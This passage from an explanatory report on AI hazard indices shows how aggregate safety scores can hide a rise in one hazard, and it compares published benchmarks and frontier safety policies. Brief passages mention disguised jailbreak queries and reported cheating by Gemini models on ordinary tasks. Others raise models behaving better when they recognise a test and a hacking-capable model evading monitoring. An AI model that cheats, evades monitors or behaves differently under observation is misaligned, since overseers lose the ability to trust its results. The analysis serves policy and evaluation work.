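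Conversely, if any position in the sorted list had got worse, at least one rule that treats the categories alike would have shown a rise, namely the rule that uses only the score in that position. If weapons had risen to 65 instead of 50, the worst-category rule would have shown a rise from 60 to 65, although the average would still have fallen from 40 to 38.75. Given the other scores, weapons could have tripled from 20 to 60 without any rule that treats the categories alike showing a rise.

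This happens because these rules ignore which category each score belongs to. A company that scores 20 on weapons and 60 on cyber attack gets the same total as one with the two scores swapped, so moving from one position to the other doesn't change the total.

With unequal weights, an average depends on which hazard has which score, and in the example it rises once weapons has a weight above about 0.36. But unequal weights help reveal a rise only in the hazard with the large weight. If weapons has a weight of 0.7 and the other three hazards have 0.1 each, a 10-point fall in weapons outweighs a 60-point rise in cyber attack. Detecting a rise in any hazard requires comparing each hazard's score with its own earlier score.

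### What can push one hazard up while others fall

If the check shows that the weapons score rose, misusers may have changed what they do, the developer may have worked harder on other hazards, or the evaluator may have changed the tests. Each cause calls for a different response.

People who want to do harm can switch methods. Imagine that 1,000 people a year try to use a model for cyber attacks and succeed 60 percent of the time, while 100 people try to use it for manipulation and succeed 40 percent of the time. That makes 640 successes, 40 of them in manipulation. The developer then cuts the success rate for cyber attacks to 20 percent, and half of the attackers turn to manipulation instead. Total successes fall to 340, but 240 of them are now in manipulation, six times as many as before. An index built from tests would not show this increase, because the model is as likely as before to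 help with any given manipulation attempt, so its manipulation score stays at 40. Detecting the increase would require counting attempts or victims.

Misusers can also switch models. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests safeguards, argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so security depends on the weakest models the attacker can reach. In a public contest reported in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, contestants in November 2026 broke through the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3 percent of attempts and those of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4 percent. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone who made twenty attempts would get through at least once 6 percent of the time with Terra and 91 percent of the time with Nemotron. When a developer strengthens its safeguards and then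 sees fewer incidents, the attackers might only have moved to other models.

Records of real misuse could show some of this switching. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches them to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a database of attackers' methods. If such records were sorted by date as well as technique, they could show attackers dropping one method for another. But they cover only the people Anthropic caught, and they would not show a hacker who turned to propaganda or moved to a competitor's model.

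Uneven safety work is a more familiar cause. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests in nine areas on 121 language models, and the results suggest that progress in one area often doesn't carry over to others. Privacy scores were almost unrelated to most of the other scores, with an average correlation of 0.13 when signs are ignored. Models that resisted jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) better tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a correlation of −0.39. Even within jailbreak resistance, a model's best and worst categories differed by 47 points on average, so training a model against one kind of trick may leave it open to another.

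Distillation, in which developers save money by training a model to imitate a stronger model's outputs, can have the same effect. Deniz and colleagues found that one kind of distillation cut an open model's resistance to adversarially altered text from 56.9 to 2.6 out of 100. A developer that measured only the model's gains in ability would miss this loss.

A score can change because the tests changed, even if the models and their users did not. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, put 9,415 Chinese queries to each of four models. Of these, 538 were plain requests. The other 8,877 disguised the same requests, for example by encoding them or hiding a harmful phrase in the first characters of successive lines. The Chinese model Kimi-K2.5 gave unsafe answers to 1.9 percent of the plain queries and 30 percent of the disguised ones, or 28 percent overall. With equal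 numbers of plain and disguised queries, its overall unsafe rate would have been about 16 percent.

Whoever marks the answers matters too. Yang and colleagues compared seven automated judges, which are AI models that decide whether an answer is unsafe, with reference labels. Stronger models had assigned these labels, and human experts had checked a sample. On the disguised queries, the judge YuFeng-XGuard caught 63.5 percent of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 12.4 percent of the safe ones. Another judge, WildGuard, caught 23.1 percent and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent. About 20 percent of the answers to disguised queries were unsafe on average. At that rate, an evaluator with YuFeng-XGuard would measure

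0.2 × 63.5 + 0.8 × 12.4 = 22.6 percent

and an evaluator with WildGuard would measure 7.1 percent. Switching from YuFeng-XGuard to WildGuard would therefore cut the published rate by more than two thirds. It could also produce a false shift between hazards, because how often the judges disagreed with the reference labels varied by category.

An evaluator can separate the effect of new tests from the effect of a new model by running the old model through the new tests. Suppose the old model scored 20 on weapons in year one and scores 35 on the year-two tests, and the new model scores 50 on them. Then 15 points of the 30-point rise come from the tests and 15 from the model. This works only if the old model is still available and the same judge marks both sets of answers.

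If the score comes from users' real requests, the evaluator can apply the year-two failure rates to the year-one mix of requests, much as demographers adjust death rates for a population's age. A rise that remains after these adjustments comes from the model. If reported harm has changed but the scores hardly have, the more likely explanation is that people are using the model differently.

### Similar totals with different weaknesses

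Several published results show models or companies with almost equal totals but quite different weaknesses. They all compare different systems at one time, so none shows a hazard growing. They do show that a company could replace one model with another and shift the danger between categories while its total barely changed.

Two developers nearly tie on EuroSafeAI's index, where higher scores are safer. Both xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai get a C+.

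| Hazard category | xAI | Z.ai | Contribution to xAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 65.4 | 62.8 | +0.7 |
| Cyber attack | 71.2 | 61.1 | +2.5 |
| Loss of control | 60.2 | 65.0 | −1.2 |
| Manipulation | 41.4 | 48.1 | −1.7 |
| **Total** | **59.6** | **59.3** | **+0.3** |

The gross difference between the two companies is about 6 points, twenty times the net difference. The choice of formula matters here, unlike in the invented example, because xAI scores higher in the top half of the sorted list and Z.ai scores higher in the bottom half. The average puts xAI slightly ahead. The geometric mean puts Z.ai ahead by 58.9 to 58.4, and comparing their worst categories puts it ahead by 48.1 to 41.4.

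A company with a clearly better total can still score worse in one category. OpenAI's total of 67.5 on the same index is nearly eight points better than xAI's, but its cyber score is worse, at 67.9 against 71.2. Emmerson and colleagues published scores for only one point in time, so the scores can't show whether either company has improved or worsened.

In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for this effect. Their benchmark, DiagSafe, comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent and Beijing Normal University. It has 3,489 prompts in Chinese and English, covering 84 kinds of harm in 34 subcategories and 11 top-level categories. Each prompt has its own list of harmful behaviours and permitted exceptions. An answer is unsafe if it includes any listed harmful behaviour and no exception applies. The unsafe rate is the share of answers that are unsafe.

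Li and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models without filters or safety instructions. They then picked three with similar overall unsafe rates, between 18.6 and 20.9 percent, and compared them by category:

| Category or subcategory | Unsafe rates among MiniMax-M3, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | 13.7% for DeepSeek, up to 18.8% for the others |
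| Suicide and self-harm | 20.1% for DeepSeek, 13.0% for Kimi |
| Intellectual property | 27.3% for MiniMax, 22.3% for Kimi |
| Radiological and nuclear (subcategory) | From 11.6% to 26.0% |
| Crime and violence | Within 0.3 points of each other |
| Animal welfare (subcategory of crime and violence) | Up to 8.3 points apart |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the safest of the three on weapons and the least safe on self-harm. A company that runs a companionship app and one that sells laboratory software should therefore choose differently among these models, but they couldn't tell this from the totals. The check also has to go below the top level, because models that differ by 0.3 points in a category can differ by 8.3 points in one of its parts, as the rows on crime and animal welfare show.

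Some of these gaps may be partly chance. If the prompts are spread evenly, each top-level category has about 317, so a rate near 16 percent has a sampling error of about 2 points. The 7-point gap on self-harm is therefore fairly convincing, and the 5-point gaps are less so. A subcategory has only about 100 prompts, and Li and colleagues chose to show the subcategories where the models differed most, so the gap on radiological and nuclear weapons is probably real but smaller than it looks.

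In the same study, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had low unsafe rates in every category, but most of its usefulness scores were below 1.5 out of 3, which suggests that it refused a lot. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B had unsafe rates mostly below 15 percent and usefulness above 2. If a company switched to a model that refuses more, the overall unsafe rate could fall and the decomposition would correctly find no rise in any hazard, but neither would measure whether the model had become less useful.

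Counting unsafe answers can also hide how useful they would be to a wrongdoer. Yang and colleagues sorted the answers to their disguised queries into seven categories and recorded which unsafe answers had medium or high practical value. Illegal activities had the lowest average unsafe rate, 18.3 percent, but the highest share of answers with practical value, 13.3 percent. Violence and terrorism had a higher unsafe rate, 20.9 percent, but only 7.7 percent of answers had practical value. If a model failed less on violence and equally more on illegal activities, its overall unsafe rate would stay the same, but it would give more usable help. Of the four models, Kimi-K2.5 had the highest unsafe rate in six categories, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest for sexual and vulgar content.

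On aiXamine, where higher scores are better, Google's Gemma4-31B and Anthropic's Claude-4.5 tie for third place with an overall score of 80.0. Claude scored 98.5 on jailbreak resistance and Gemma 73.6, but Gemma scored 79.0 on fairness and Claude 62.7. A bank worried about discrimination and a company worried about determined attackers would choose different models. Deniz and colleagues tried six sets of weights for different uses, such as healthcare and coding, and GPT-4o ranked 13 places higher under its best set than under its worst.

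### Evidence of change over time

There is much less evidence that hazards have shifted over time. Deniz and colleagues made the most complete comparison, running the same tests on older and newer models from seven families. In four families, the overall score improved but the privacy score fell, by 2.1 points for Claude, 6.8 for Qwen, 13.5 for Llama and 21.7 for GPT.

Their overall score is a plain average of the nine area scores, so the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 can be split the same way as in the invented example. Higher scores are better here.

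| Area | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 51.4 | 90.2 | +4.3 |
| Resistance to adversarially altered text | 62.6 | 71.6 | +1.0 |
| Secure code | 73.1 | 79.7 | +0.7 |
| Avoiding made-up facts | 77.5 | 83.9 | +0.7 |
| Handling unusual styles of text | 86.9 | 89.5 | +0.3 |
| Fairness | 67.5 | 68.8 | +0.1 |
| Safety alignment | 97.5 | 95.6 | −0.2 |
| Answering harmless requests | 94.4 | 87.9 | −0.7 |
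| Privacy | 91.1 | 69.4 | −2.4 |
| **Overall** | **78.0** | **81.8** | **+3.8** |

The overall score rose by 3.8 points, but the changes behind it total 10.5 points when falls are counted as well as rises. Without the gain in jailbreak resistance, the overall score would have fallen by about half a point. Both models were given the same tests, so different tests can't explain the result. OpenAI's safety work or training data might explain it, and so might the company's filters, which Deniz and colleagues left on.

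This is evidence of a shift, but it has limits. The privacy tests include asking a model to reproduce email addresses from the Enron archive and to judge whether sharing certain information would be acceptable. Poor results on these tests are very different from help with a biological weapon. Some of the pairs are also poorly matched. The Llama comparison pairs a 3-billion-parameter model with a much larger one, so size may explain part of the change. The pattern isn't universal either. Grok 4 did better than Grok 3 overall and on privacy, but its score for avoiding made-up facts fell from 74.0 to 66.0, which a check of privacy alone would miss.

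Two OpenAI models provide an example closer to the severe hazards, in which an indicator for loss of control improved while one for cyber attack got worse. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes a test with 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra turned them into working attacks much more often than Sol did, using far less text, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

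The two results don't prove that the cyber risk from ordinary users rose, because OpenAI measured the hacking ability under a special access arrangement and the default version has different restrictions. The improvement in behaviour is also uncertain because, as OpenAI notes, a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Still, an index that combined the two indicators could improve or worsen depending on how its builder scaled them, and either way readers would learn less from its total than from the two separate results.

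Concordia AI comes closest to tracking individual hazards over time, with a separate Risk Index for each of four hazards. Its 2025 report covers models from 15 developers. Over one year, the highest index that any model had reached rose by 17 percent for chemistry, 31 percent for cyber attack, 38 percent for biology and 50 percent for loss of control.

These figures show hazards growing at different speeds. They can't show one hazard falling while another rises, because a record high can only rise or stay the same. If all four indices had started at 100, their average would have risen to 134, but the average alone would not show that loss of control had grown about three times as fast as chemical risk.

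Trends for individual model families are more informative. Risk scores for Alibaba's Qwen models and MiniMax's models, like those for DeepSeek's, rose early and then fell for cyber attack, biology and chemistry. Concordia AI reports no similar fall for loss of control, which would fit a shift in risk toward that area but doesn't show that risk there rose. Scores for Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply on biology, while scores for the GPT and Claude families stayed low in all four areas.

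Uneven gains in capability probably explain much of the uneven growth in risk. The best score on a test of exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year, while scores on a test of knowledge relevant to chemical weapons rose only slightly. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. If safeguards stay about the same everywhere, risk grows fastest in the areas where capability grows fastest.

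The UK's AI Security Institute also reports trends area by area in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It found that the best models went from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to expert-level ones in 2025. Their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from below 5 percent in late 2023 to above 40 percent, and they now outperform experts with PhDs on open-ended questions and laboratory troubleshooting in chemistry and biology. These are all gains in ability, so they add to the evidence of uneven growth but don't show a fall in one hazard offsetting a rise in another.

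Gray Swan's tracker has 78 reports on individual models and keeps its test items private. It may eventually provide better evidence, but the newest reports don't yet show change over time. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 percent of runs on ordinary tasks and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, but their reports are dated only six days apart, so the two are more likely to be different members of one family than successive versions. The reports on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol have the same date. Astra did better than Sol on chemical misuse, biological misuse and cheating, so a better result on one of the three didn't offset a worse result on another.

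Anyone using the tracker to look for shifts should compare two models only on tests that have results for both. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon has 8, so averages of all their results would cover different hazards. The test versions should also match, since Gray Swan was already adding results from version 2.0 of its prompt injection benchmark in December 2026.

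## Setting a reduction target that shifting cannot satisfy

Comparing category scores reveals a hidden rise in one hazard only after it has happened. The wording of a reduction commitment can prevent such a rise, because it determines whether a company that lets one hazard grow has kept its promise.

### What a target on the total rewards

Suppose the company in the invented example promises to cut its total by 10 percent, from 40 to 36. Each of the four categories has a weight of a quarter, so the four scores must fall by a combined 16 points. Lowering a score by one point costs $1 million for cyber attack or manipulation, $3 million for loss of control and $5 million for weapons.

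The company's least expensive option is to take all 16 points from cyber attack and manipulation, for $16 million. Cutting every category by 10 percent would produce the same total for $32 million.

With unequal weights, the company would divide the cost of a point by the category's weight and start where the result is lowest. Costs also tend to rise as a company uses up the easy fixes. The cheapest plan then makes

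(cost of the next point) / (weight)

equal in every category the company works on. Economists call this equal marginal cost. A category whose first point already costs more than this common value gets no work at all. If each point cut made the next one in that category $0.1 million dearer, the company would start on loss of control only after cutting 20 points each from cyber attack and manipulation. It would start on weapons only when the total had fallen to 15 and the manipulation score to zero.

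The company also has a financial reason to let the weapons score rise. More capable models tend to know more about weapons, so suppose the score will climb from 20 to 50 unless the company pays $5 million for each point it holds back. Holding the score at 20 would cost $150 million, and the promised cut would cost another $16 million. If the company instead lets the score climb and cuts 46 points from the cyber attack and manipulation scores, it reaches the same total of 36 for $46 million. A manager who simply approves the projects that lower the total most cheaply, without wanting more dangerous models, would end up with much the same scores as year two of the example.

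### When this flexibility helps and when it does harm

If the weights are right, so that a point does the same damage in every category, the cheapest plan is also a good one. The $32 million that bought 16 points across all four categories would buy 32 points in cyber attack and manipulation, preventing twice as much harm. A rule that made the company spread its effort evenly would leave people less safe for the same money.

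Safety engineers already accept some trades of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a risk can be acceptable if equal or greater reductions have been made elsewhere. European transport regulation has a related principle, that a new system should introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Such rules are easiest to apply when the harms are alike. For example, a railway that makes one crossing slightly more dangerous and another much safer can compare the expected deaths at both.

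Errors in the weights matter more in a target than in a ranking. Too low a weight on weapons might move a few companies up or down a place in a ranking, but in a target it gives every company a reason to save money on reducing weapons risk. If a weapons point does five times as much damage as any other, the company met its year-two target while making things worse by 100 points of ordinary damage (30 × 5 − 50).

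### Goodhart's law and the work nobody measures

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later paraphrased this as the popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

A model's refusal rate may be a decent sign of safety as long as developers train the model to be careful in general. But once a company has promised a certain rate, it can train on requests that resemble the test, which raises the rate without much changing how the model treats unfamiliar requests.

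In a 1991 paper, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled a related problem, in which a worker divides effort between several tasks and an employer who can't observe that effort directly pays according to measured results. If the worker cares only about the total effort, an employer who wants work done on every task must pay the same for an extra hour on each, because the worker will put no effort into a task that pays less. One of their examples is that teachers may neglect curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depends on pupils' test scores, because the tests don't measure those things.

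The model implies that strong rewards for reducing the total could draw AI safety researchers away from loss of control, which is harder to test than cyber attack. An AI company might then do less about loss of control than it would have done with no target. Holmström and Milgrom's remedies include weaker rewards for the measurable task and assigning easily measured work and hard-to-measure work to different people. The company could similarly keep the target from determining the budget and staffing of its loss-of-control team, whose work can barely affect the total.

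Good evidence shows that developers optimise for published scores, though the clearest cases involve rankings of quality. In April 2025, Meta entered a special chat version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. It reached second place, but the public version later came 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before launching Llama 4.

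The evidence is weaker for safety scores. On EuroSafeAI's index, several developers scored almost perfectly on HarmBench's blunt requests but much worse on the other weapons test. Training on familiar requests would produce that pattern, but so would HarmBench having become too easy.

### Five rules applied to the example

The table applies five possible targets to four outcomes, all starting from the year-one scores of 20 for weapons, 60 for cyber attack, and 40 each for loss of control and manipulation. The first results column shows year two of the invented example. In the second, loss of control rises from 40 to 60 while cyber attack falls to 30 and manipulation to 20. In the third, weapons rises by one point and loss of control falls from 40 to 10. In the fourth, no score changes.

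| Target | Weapons 20 to 50 (year two) | Loss of control 40 to 60 | Weapons 20 to 21, loss of control 40 to 10 | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total falls by at least 10% | Met (40 to 35) | Met (40 to 32.5) | Met (40 to 32.75) | Missed |
| Worst category stays at or below 60 | Met (50) | Met (60) | Met (60) | Met |
| No category rises | Missed | Missed | Missed | Met |
| Weapons stays at or below 30 | Missed | Met | Met | Met |
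| Total with half the weight on weapons falls by at least 10% | Missed (33.3 to 40) | Met (33.3 to 28.3) | Met (33.3 to 28.8) | Missed |

Year two meets the targets on the plain total and on the worst category. It misses the other three targets, which all either refer to weapons by name or compare each category with its own past. Stricter formulas wouldn't have helped if they still treated the categories alike, because no such formula can show a rise in year two.

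The extra weight on weapons can be smaller than a half. For the total merely to rise in year two, weapons needs a weight above about 0.36. For the company to miss a 10 percent cut, the condition is

50w + 30(1 − w) > 0.9 × (20w + 46.7(1 − w))

where w is the weight on weapons, and this holds when w is above about 0.27. A larger promised cut therefore gives some protection against shifting, because the company has less room to offset a rise. But the weighted target, like the weapons ceiling, protects only against a rise in weapons.

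Only the no-increase rule catches a rise in any category. But a company could meet that rule by doing nothing, so it has to accompany a target for the total.

### What a no-increase rule costs

The no-increase rule also forbids outcomes that almost everyone would prefer. If the weapons score rises from 20 to 21 while the loss-of-control score drops from 40 to 10, the company has broken its promise. Yet someone would prefer the original scores only if they thought a weapons point does more than thirty times as much damage as a loss-of-control point.

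It costs money too. These are the cheapest ways to reach a total of 36 with the costs above, when the weapons score would climb to 50 if left alone:

| Rule in addition to a total of 36 | Weapons score | Points cut from cyber attack and manipulation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 46 | $46 million |
| Weapons at or below 30 | 30 | 26 | $126 million |
| No category more than 4 points above its baseline | 24 | 20 | $150 million |
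| No category rises | 20 | 16 | $166 million |

The no-increase rule costs $120 million more than the target on the total alone. Preventing a one-point increase in weapons costs as much as cutting five points from cyber attack, so the extra money is best spent on weapons only if a weapons point does more than five times as much damage as a cyber attack point. Many people would say that it does, but the rule also requires spending to stop growth in any other category, even one where the damage is slight.

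Chance is a more practical difficulty. If the risk in four equally noisy categories does not change, at least one will still appear to have got worse in 15 years out of 16. Suppose instead that every category has truly improved by 5 points, and the measured change in each has a standard error of 7 points, as it can with 100 fresh requests a year. At least one category will still appear to have got worse about two thirds of the time.

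A tolerance band deals with this by allowing each score to rise a little. With 100 requests per category, the band would have to be about 16 points wide to keep false alarms to 5 percent in years when nothing has changed, so the weapons score could rise from 20 to 36 without breaking the rule. Testing 1,600 requests per category could shrink the band to about 4 points. A company that wants a lenient rule therefore has a reason to keep its tests small, so the commitment should fix the number of requests as well as the width of the band.

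The band should also be measured from the baseline, not from last year's score. With a 4-point band on each year's change, the weapons score could rise from 20 to 40 over five years without breaking the rule. A 4-point band around a fixed baseline of 20 would limit it to 24. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar danger when developers judge new models by the extra risk they add to what already exists. If the comparison is with the previous model or a competitor's latest, the absolute risk can keep growing unnoticed, which they call a "boiling frog" dynamic.

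Uncertainty in measurement is a reason to require a score below the stated ceiling. A model that gives harmful help in 30 percent of all possible weapons requests might do so in only 25 of a sample of 100. To be 95 percent confident that the true score is below a ceiling of 30, an evaluator would need to measure 22 or lower on a sample of that size. A commitment can allow small rises within a tolerance band in the less dangerous categories and set a safety margin below the weapons ceiling, where missing a real breach would be much worse than a false alarm.

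Margins are hard to set for capabilities that are still growing. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in the public change log for its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer the policy mentioned. The company said its techniques couldn't give confident predictions of this kind, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

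### Limits on each hazard in current practice

Existing commitments mostly set limits for each hazard separately. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this approach in 2023, gave an early explanation of it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, calling these promises if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay releasing or developing the model if they aren't ready.

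The main example of what Karnofsky called a tripwire is a model's ability to guide a malicious novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. Once a model has this ability, the developer may release it only if a determined person would reliably fail to get that help from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. The practical tests are easier than making a weapon, so a developer can build in a buffer by acting when the tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

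Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive can accept the same commitment. Those who expect it soon would expect new safeguards soon, while those who think it is far off would expect to do little more than testing. Because each tripwire concerns one capability, a developer can't make a weapons-capable model acceptable to release by making it better at resisting hackers.

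An if-then commitment, however, does not require a developer to reduce anything. It has no baseline or percentage target, and a developer whose models stay below the tripwire can meet it without improving any safeguard.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR compared the published policies of twelve companies and found capability thresholds in nine. Most of the twelve covered biological weapons and cyber attack. Only two, from Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, listed manipulation as a threat.

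OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set separate thresholds for each risk category. Its commitments applied when any one category became more severe, because capabilities in different areas don't necessarily improve at the same rate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. A model that reaches the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Separate limits, like an index, cover only the hazards on the list. Persuasion, for example, was a tracked category in 2023 but isn't one in the 2025 version.

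The Critical level came into use in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached that level for cybersecurity, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had. Astra had behaved better than its predecessor in misalignment tests, but under the framework its hacking ability alone was enough to require stronger safeguards.

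A developer can still change separate limits by rewriting the document that contains them. In mid-August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra neared the threshold, and that its new monitoring had a compute overhead of about 20 percent.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels in four domains: weapons, cyber attack, harmful manipulation, and AI research combined with misalignment. The April 2026 version added a lower tier of levels for some domains, to catch risks that are significant but less than severe. If a model reaches none of the levels, the company considers its risk acceptable. If it reaches one, the company judges whether the safeguards for that level are good enough, and may take into account what other public models can already do.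 A release could therefore pass because it adds little to an already dangerous market, and a series of such releases could gradually raise the total risk, a pattern known as the boiling frog dynamic.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds: known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel types of these weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None is specifically about cyber attack or manipulation. Anthropic recommends safeguards for the whole industry at each threshold but no longer promises to follow all of them if its competitors don't.

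Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report with an assessment of each threat, an overall assessment, and an argument about whether the benefits justify the risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the think tank GovAI, considers the reports valuable but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The reports also don't contain a total that anyone could promise to cut. The claims about misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

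Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must set separate limits for each systemic risk they identify. According to METR, they do this by defining measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, though they can add other measures, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies must leave a safety margin for weaknesses in the tests, safeguards that people might get around, and abilities that improve after the assessment. The Code also covers more than company practice does. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, no company's framework comprehensively covered all four of the Code's default risks.

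The Code also asks signatories to judge whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, but it gives them no formula for combining the four.

### The case for having a total as well

People who want a total alongside the limits point out that a company can score just below every limit. Suppose each of the four categories has a ceiling of 60. A company that scores 59 on all four passes, while one that scores 61 on cyber attack and 10 on everything else fails. If the total is the average of the four scores, it is 59 for the company that passes and about 23 for the one that fails. Under Google DeepMind's rule, a model slightly below the capability level in every domain similarly counts as acceptable.

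Suppose a regulator allows each of four hazards a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, and that the disasters are independent. A company just under all four limits then has nearly a 4 percent chance of causing at least one disaster a year. With nine such companies, the chance of at least one disaster is about 30 percent. Every company has complied, but nobody has decided that a 30 percent risk is acceptable. Adding more categories raises the total further, because each new limit allows some additional risk.

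Defenders of separate limits can reply that some risks are unacceptable whatever the total is. A weapons score of 61 might mean that a novice could make a pathogen, and low scores elsewhere would not make up for that. Ziosi and colleagues consider it an open question whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. They also find that company frameworks often omit how to combine risks or leave it implicit.

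Another argument for a total is that a ceiling gives companies no reason to improve once they are under it. British nuclear regulation addresses this with two limits. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A target on the total can put similar pressure on AI companies, but it lets them choose where to improve.

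The two kinds of rule can therefore go in one commitment, much as some arms treaties put sub-limits inside an overall limit. In the example, the company could promise a total of 36 or less, with no category more than 4 points above its baseline. That target works sensibly for all four outcomes in the table of rules. The company misses it if weapons rises to 50, if loss of control rises to 60 or if nothing changes, and meets it if weapons rises by one point while loss of control falls by 30. If a company's weapons score is already 45 at the baseline, the commitment also needs a weapons ceiling, because the 4-point band would keep the score from rising much further but would not require it to fall.

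Even this combination assumes that the hazards don't affect each other. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its categories were likely to interact, and its 2025 framework gives an example. A model that was good at hacking and could work for long periods without direction might evade the company's monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk. Both abilities could rise to just below their limits without breaking either one, and an average would treat the two rises as unrelated.

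Developers could cover such interactions in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Some researchers want developers to argue in their safety cases that the chance of any catastrophe from a system is below an acceptable level, which would require them to consider how its abilities combine. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says that it is building towards safety cases, and that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

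## How climate, ozone and arms treaties have counted a total

Since the 1980s, governments have promised to cut combined totals, with separate ones for greenhouse gases, for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and for nuclear warheads. Each group of negotiators had to decide how much of one component could make up for another, and the groups reached different answers. For disasters, governments chose not to use a combined total.

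### The Kyoto Protocol's basket of gases

The *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, in the Centre for International Law's text, required industrialised countries to limit their emissions of six gases or families of gases, counted as a single total in "carbon dioxide equivalent". Together they aimed to bring emissions at least 5 percent below 1990 levels in the years 2008 to 2012. Each country's allowance for those five years was a set percentage of its 1990 emissions, multiplied by five. A country could choose which of the gases to cut. The list of gases was negotiated, since a draft in the files of the UN climate secretariat, the UNFCCC, covered only carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide.

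Converting a gas to carbon dioxide equivalent takes one multiplication. The weight is the gas's global warming potential, or GWP:

GWP = (heat trapped over H years by 1 kg of the gas) / (heat trapped over H years by 1 kg of carbon dioxide)

A gas's global warming potential, its weight relative to carbon dioxide, depends on how strongly it traps heat, how long it stays in the air, and the chosen number of years, H, over which its warming is counted. Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but lasts only about 12 years, so its weight shrinks as H grows. UNFCCC's *Information on Global Warming Potentials* (2004) lists methane's values from the 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as 62 over 20 years, 23 over 100 years and 7 over 500 years. A pipeline that leaks 1,000 tonnes of methane therefore adds 62,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to a country's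 total if H is 20, but 23,000 tonnes if H is 100. The IPCC has since raised the 20-year value to just over 80 and the 100-year value to between 27 and 30, but using 100 years instead of 20 still cuts methane's weight by almost two thirds.

The choice also moves the trend. Between 1990 and 2000, the European Community's emissions of carbon dioxide went from 3,342 to 3,325 million tonnes, methane from 20.3 to 16.3 million, and nitrous oxide from 1.29 to 1.09 million. These are the totals for the three gases under the 2001 weights:

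| Years counted (H) | Weight of methane | Weight of nitrous oxide | 1990 total (million tonnes) | 2000 total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62 | 275 | 4,957 | 4,634 | −6.5% |
| 100 | 23 | 296 | 4,192 | 4,022 | −4.0% |
| 500 | 7 | 156 | 3,686 | 3,609 | −2.1% |

If the Community had promised to cut these three gases by 5 percent over the decade, it would have kept its promise under the 20-year weights and broken it under the 100-year weights. Physics determines the weights once someone has picked the time horizon, H, but the choice of H depends on how much people care about warming soon compared with warming later. Kyoto's negotiators chose a horizon of 100 years and used the IPCC's 1995 values, which gave methane a weight of 21. The IPCC estimated that its weights were accurate to within 35 percent.

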